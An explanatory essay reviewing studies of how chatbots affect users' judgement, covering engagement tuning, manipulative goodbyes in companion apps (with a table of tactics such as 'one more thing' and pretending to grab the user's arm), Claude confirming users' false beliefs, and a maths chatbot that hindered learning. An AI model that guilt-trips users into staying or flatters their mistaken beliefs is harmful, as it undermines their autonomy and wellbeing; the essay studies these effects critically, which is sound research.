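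People who explain their reasoning less often may get worse at it, as Furedi feared would happen to people who are always nudged. Hall and Hart measured how much people thought during one conversation, which shows their use of judgement rather than their capacity for it. To test the capacity, researchers could have people bring their problems to a validating or a challenging chatbot for a few months, then take the chatbot away and show them strangers' quarrels, only some of which the narrator had caused. People whose judgement had weakened should be worse at identifying those. If they judged the strangers' quarrels well but one of their own badly, that would suggest they could still judge a case but had stopped expecting to be wrong.

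## 2025 onwards: chatbots built to keep people talking

Companies can tune a chatbot for engagement, which means adjusting it so that people use it longer or return more often, whether or not it flatters them. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, whose chatbots act as friends, lovers or fictional characters, have an obvious reason to do this because companionship is their product. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with general assistants such as ChatGPT.

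So far, researchers have measured how such chatbots affect users' moods and friendships far more often than how they affect users' judgement.

### What a company can measure and change

A company can record how long each conversation lasts, how many messages a user sends, how soon she comes back and whether she cancels her subscription. It can then use these figures to choose between versions of the chatbot, as the meditation app did with its reminders, or to train the model by rewarding replies that led people to write again.

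Several features could do well in such tests. A chatbot with a memory can ask how yesterday's job interview went. A warm manner makes it pleasant to talk to, a question at the end of each reply invites another message, and an appeal at parting makes leaving feel rude. But each of these can also have an innocent purpose. For example, memory saves people from repeating themselves, and questions can help a chatbot understand what someone needs, as they help a doctor.

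Outsiders can document what chatbots do more easily than why they do it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. "Relationship-seeking" behaviour, such as joking, confiding in the user and claiming to have feelings, rose by almost a point a year on a scale from 1 to 10. Engagement tuning might explain the rise, but so might training on users' ratings, which rewards approval rather than time spent chatting. OpenAI has described training of this kind.

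The evidence that design affects use is better. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different versions of ChatGPT and asked them to talk to it for at least five minutes a day. Those who typed averaged 4.4 minutes, those who spoke to a neutral voice 5.6, and those who spoke to a more expressive and responsive voice 6.2. The neutral voice alone produced about two thirds of the increase seen with the expressive voice, perhaps because speaking takes longer than reading.

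### One more thing before you go

De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. For each of six apps, they ran 200 conversations in which they exchanged four messages with a chatbot, said goodbye and recorded the reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative by the researchers' criteria, and the rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a well-being app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

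The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to need her, demanding an answer, hinting at something she would miss, and pretending to physically hold her back. A friendly host might also say "You're leaving already?", one of the milder examples, so some readers would put the rate of manipulation lower.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered each goodbye with one of six replies, chosen at random, and the person could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

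| The chatbot's reply | Average time before leaving | Further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Suggests it is too early to leave | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Mentions "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Curiosity helped explain why people stayed for the "one more thing", and anger helped explain the extra messages after every tactic. Anger did not make people stay longer, which suggests that angry people wrote a quick retort and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving. In 43%, the person was polite, including one participant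 who reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough".

These tactics affected only when people left, and the delays were short. Most people seem to have remained clear about what they wanted. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it didn't depend on a long acquaintance. But nobody has measured the effect of hearing such appeals every night for a year.

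The tactics differ in what a user could learn from them. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye and 74 after the chatbot pretended to grab the user's arm, but only 43 after "one more thing", the tactic that kept people longest. People who find a chatbot clingy may become warier of the next one, but those who were just curious may not realise there was a tactic.

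De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether developers wrote these appeals into the apps' instructions, training favoured them, or they arose some other way. A company can still check how its chatbot responds when users say goodbye and change that behaviour, and Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave.

### A month of daily conversations

Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks. They assigned each person to use a chatbot through text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic" use, meaning compulsive use that disrupts the rest of someone's life.

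In the revised version of the paper, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. An early version, from March 2025, had reported small advantages for the voices after adjusting for how long each person talked. But the voices made people talk longer, so the adjustment compared different sorts of people. Six minutes a day was typical for someone speaking to the expressive voice, but a person who typed for that long was keener than most of the people who typed.

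People who chose to talk longer, however, fared worse on all four measures. Average daily use ranged from one minute to almost 28. Heavier users ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels.

This correlation does not show that long conversations made people lonely. Suppose Omar's flatmate moves out in the second week. He feels lonelier and starts talking to ChatGPT for twenty minutes a night because the flat is empty. The study would record heavy use and growing loneliness, although the flatmate's departure caused both. Adjusting for Omar's loneliness at the start would not help, since he wasn't lonely then. Researchers could test the effect of talking time by randomly assigning some people to talk for five minutes a day and others for thirty, so that people whose flatmates move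 out would be split roughly evenly between the groups.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that the same 981 people preferred human emotional support at the beginning and moved towards AI during the month. Daily practice could have caused this shift, but without a comparison group, it could also be due to something else that changed over those weeks.

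Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing engagement tuning, because they varied the chatbot's warmth. They adjusted the internal activity of a freely available model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to openly affectionate. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks.

In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 0 to 100 scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who used the warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and at the end of the month they were about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who used the cold versions.

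The most affectionate version of the chatbot put some people off, and a moderately warm one produced the most attachment. A company that tuned its chatbot to increase use would probably settle on a similar level of warmth. People clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but this had no effect on how engaging they found it.

Kirk and colleagues compare the results to addiction, in which people may keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. They found this pattern in 23% of their participants. Some people would show it through random variation alone, so the difference between chatbot versions is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern.

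A person can want something more while liking it less without losing autonomy. On Frankfurt's account, it would also matter whether they wished to be rid of the desire, and sadness at parting doesn't settle that. A habit doesn't show that anyone has manipulated them, either. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chats.

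### Two weeks without AI

Researchers have also tried taking chatbots away from people who already used them. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and paid them to do so. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

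The people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others and met more people in person. The effect on loneliness was small (0.10 standard deviations), but it was still present, at 0.16, two weeks after they could use AI again. At that point they also reported more "autonomy" and competence, by about 0.18 standard deviations each.

That finding is less relevant to autonomous judgement than it sounds, because the autonomy score, taken from a questionnaire about psychological needs, measures how free people feel in what they do rather than how well they judge. The groups' scores did not differ at the end of the two weeks, and the later difference was only just significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Nearly 30% of participants did not answer the later survey. Participants who went two weeks without AI may also have felt freer and more capable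 because they had managed it.

Of these people, 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, so the trial provides little evidence about AI companions or manipulation. It is more relevant to the conditions claim, because some participants described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. A colleague who hears about a plan this way may raise an objection that nobody asked for.

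The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), followed Character.AI users for about a year. It reports that heavier use was associated with lower well-being, apparently because heavier users saw less of other people. But users chose how much to use it, and only 439 of the original 1,182 answered the second survey. As with Omar, an unrecorded change in their lives could have caused both the heavier use and the lower well-being.

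### What people let Claude decide

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They investigated whether people like conversations in which a chatbot takes over their judgement, but did not study engagement tuning.

They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into putting the economy before wildlife when she cares more about wildlife, or draft a letter to the planners for her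 that misstates her position.

The researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion, because a transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values. For beliefs, the potential was severe if the chatbot confirmed a delusion or made up information. For value judgements, it was severe if the user systematically left moral questions to the chatbot, and for actions, if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of their life. The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as regret or steps taken because of a false belief.

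| What the chatbot could distort | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. When Claude distorted beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with what the user already thought, and rarely by outright invention. Some users came to believe in conspiracies and ended relationships or confronted people as a result. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and later wrote that "it wasn't me".

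The rates are rough. Another Claude model did the classifying, and its ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which leaves room for many errors on a four-level scale from none to severe. A conversation with the potential for distortion may also do no harm. For example, a man who asks Claude to word a difficult email may get one that says exactly what he means. But actual distortion is probably more common than the signs of it, since few people return to a chatbot to report that they regret its advice.

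The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion, and to those in which they had evidently adopted a false belief. But approval was well below average when there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values, probably because many had noticed and regretted it.

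A company that trained its chatbot to maximise such ratings could therefore encourage distortions that users fail to notice. Sharma and colleagues tested a milder case, in which a model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies chose among possible answers from Claude. Its choices did not much change the share of disempowering replies, so this kind of training may not cause the problem, but it doesn't prevent it.

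Sharma and colleagues say they measured outcomes, not capacities, and looked at each conversation separately. They found users who asked whether to shower or eat first and who described being unable to decide anything alone. These users may have lost that ability by relying on Claude, or they may have turned to Claude because a crisis had already left them unable to decide. Following the same people over time would help to distinguish these explanations.

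### Schneider's slowly warming water

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks that serious damage could arrive without any dramatic loss. In *Chatbot Epistemology* (Schneider, 2025), she compares users to the proverbial frog that leaps out of scalding water but stays in a pot that warms slowly until it dies. (Real frogs jump out.) Her argument combines many factors, including fabricated answers, weak privacy laws, addictive design and trust in digital companions. Its main steps are roughly these:

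1. Users cannot tell whether a chatbot's answers are well founded.
2. They trust the answers anyway, because the chatbot adapts to them and seems to share a unique journey with them.
3. Companies use what they know about people, and techniques from psychology and neuroscience, to keep them using the chatbot.
4. The effects build up so gradually that users don't resist, and their autonomy diminishes.

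Schneider supports her claim about well-founded answers with two theories of when a belief is justified. Reliabilists say the belief must come from a process that usually produces true beliefs, while internalists say the believer must have access to the reasons for it. She thinks chatbots fail both standards, because they make things up and users cannot see how they arrive at an answer.

The second complaint is weaker than it seems. In Schneider's own example of reliabilism, someone can know that she is holding an espresso cup without understanding how her eyes work. Similarly, a traveller who has checked fifty of a chatbot's answers about train times has good evidence that it is reliable on that subject. That seems to meet Scanlon's condition that an autonomous person have independent reasons for trusting a source. How often chatbots make things up depends on the model and the subject, and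 Schneider agrees that each system needs its own assessment. She was writing mainly about the models of August 2024.

Kirk's trial gives some support to the idea that people trust a friendly chatbot more. On a scale from 0 to 100, warmth moved people about 14 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend instead of a tool. But it raised their reliance, which included acting on the chatbot's advice, by less than 3 points. Talking about emotional subjects instead of politics raised reliance by almost 9 points. A person's reason for using a chatbot may therefore affect their reliance on it more than its friendliness does.

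Evidence about addictive design is also incomplete, because it is unclear whether anyone planned the companion apps' manipulative goodbyes. Many of De Freitas's participants noticed and resented the clinging. Most of Sharma's users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, so Schneider's metaphor fits them better.

Whether small effects add up depends on how quickly people recover from them. Suppose a woman checks all of a chatbot's important claims at first, and each month she loses 5% of whatever habit of checking she still has. After two years she checks only 29% of them. If occasional bad experiences also restore a tenth of the lost habit each month, her checking levels off at about 67%. These figures are invented. Schneider needs evidence that real people are more like the first case, and a four-week trial can hardly supply it.

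It is also unclear what "diminished autonomy" would mean for someone who improves in one way and gets worse in another. Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, treat epistemic autonomy as a set of features that people can have to different degrees, including working things out for oneself and trusting others with good reason. The traveller now works out fewer journeys alone, but her trust in the chatbot is based on fifty checks. On this view, she may have lost little or no autonomy. A user who stops working things out and also stops checking her sources has lost much more.

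### Losing a skill to an honest tool

People can lose a skill because a tool is convenient, even if nobody manipulates them. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report an experiment in which nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey practised mathematics. Some used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and a control group had only books and notes.

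During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group, and those given hints scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, while those who had received hints did about as well as it. The ordinary chatbot apparently gave students answers they would otherwise have had to work out, although it wasn't designed to steer or flatter them.

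These students learned less than the control group, but that doesn't mean they lost an ability they already had. The exam also covered only the mathematics they had just practised, so it does not show whether they became worse at judging other things. But the study did compare their unaided performance with that of a fair control group, which the studies of companion apps have not done.

Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, recognise their values or act on them. They give the example of a navigator who can no longer steer by the stars but has GPS, so she still knows where she is and can go where she wants. Checking sources and noticing bad arguments are much more likely to be skills people need for those purposes.

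Leila, the treasurer of a tenants' association, used to read the building's accounts line by line. For three years an honest chatbot has summarised them accurately and pointed out anything odd. It does this so well that she has stopped reading the accounts herself, and her skill has weakened. When a contractor hands her an estimate at a meeting, she misses a duplicate charge she would once have caught.

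Ben's companion app pleads with him every night not to leave. It manipulates him, and he often stays longer than he meant to. But he still does his own accounts and argues about them with his sister, so he gets as much practice at making judgements as before. After a few weeks he finds the pleading funny, and when his gym offers him "one last thing" as he tries to cancel his membership, he recognises the tactic.

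The two kinds of influence can also combine. If Ben's app persuaded him that his sister was trying to control him and offered to handle the accounts instead, he could lose both his practice at doing the accounts and his best critic. The fair comparison would then be with Leila, whose chatbot also did the accounts but never tried to keep her from anyone.
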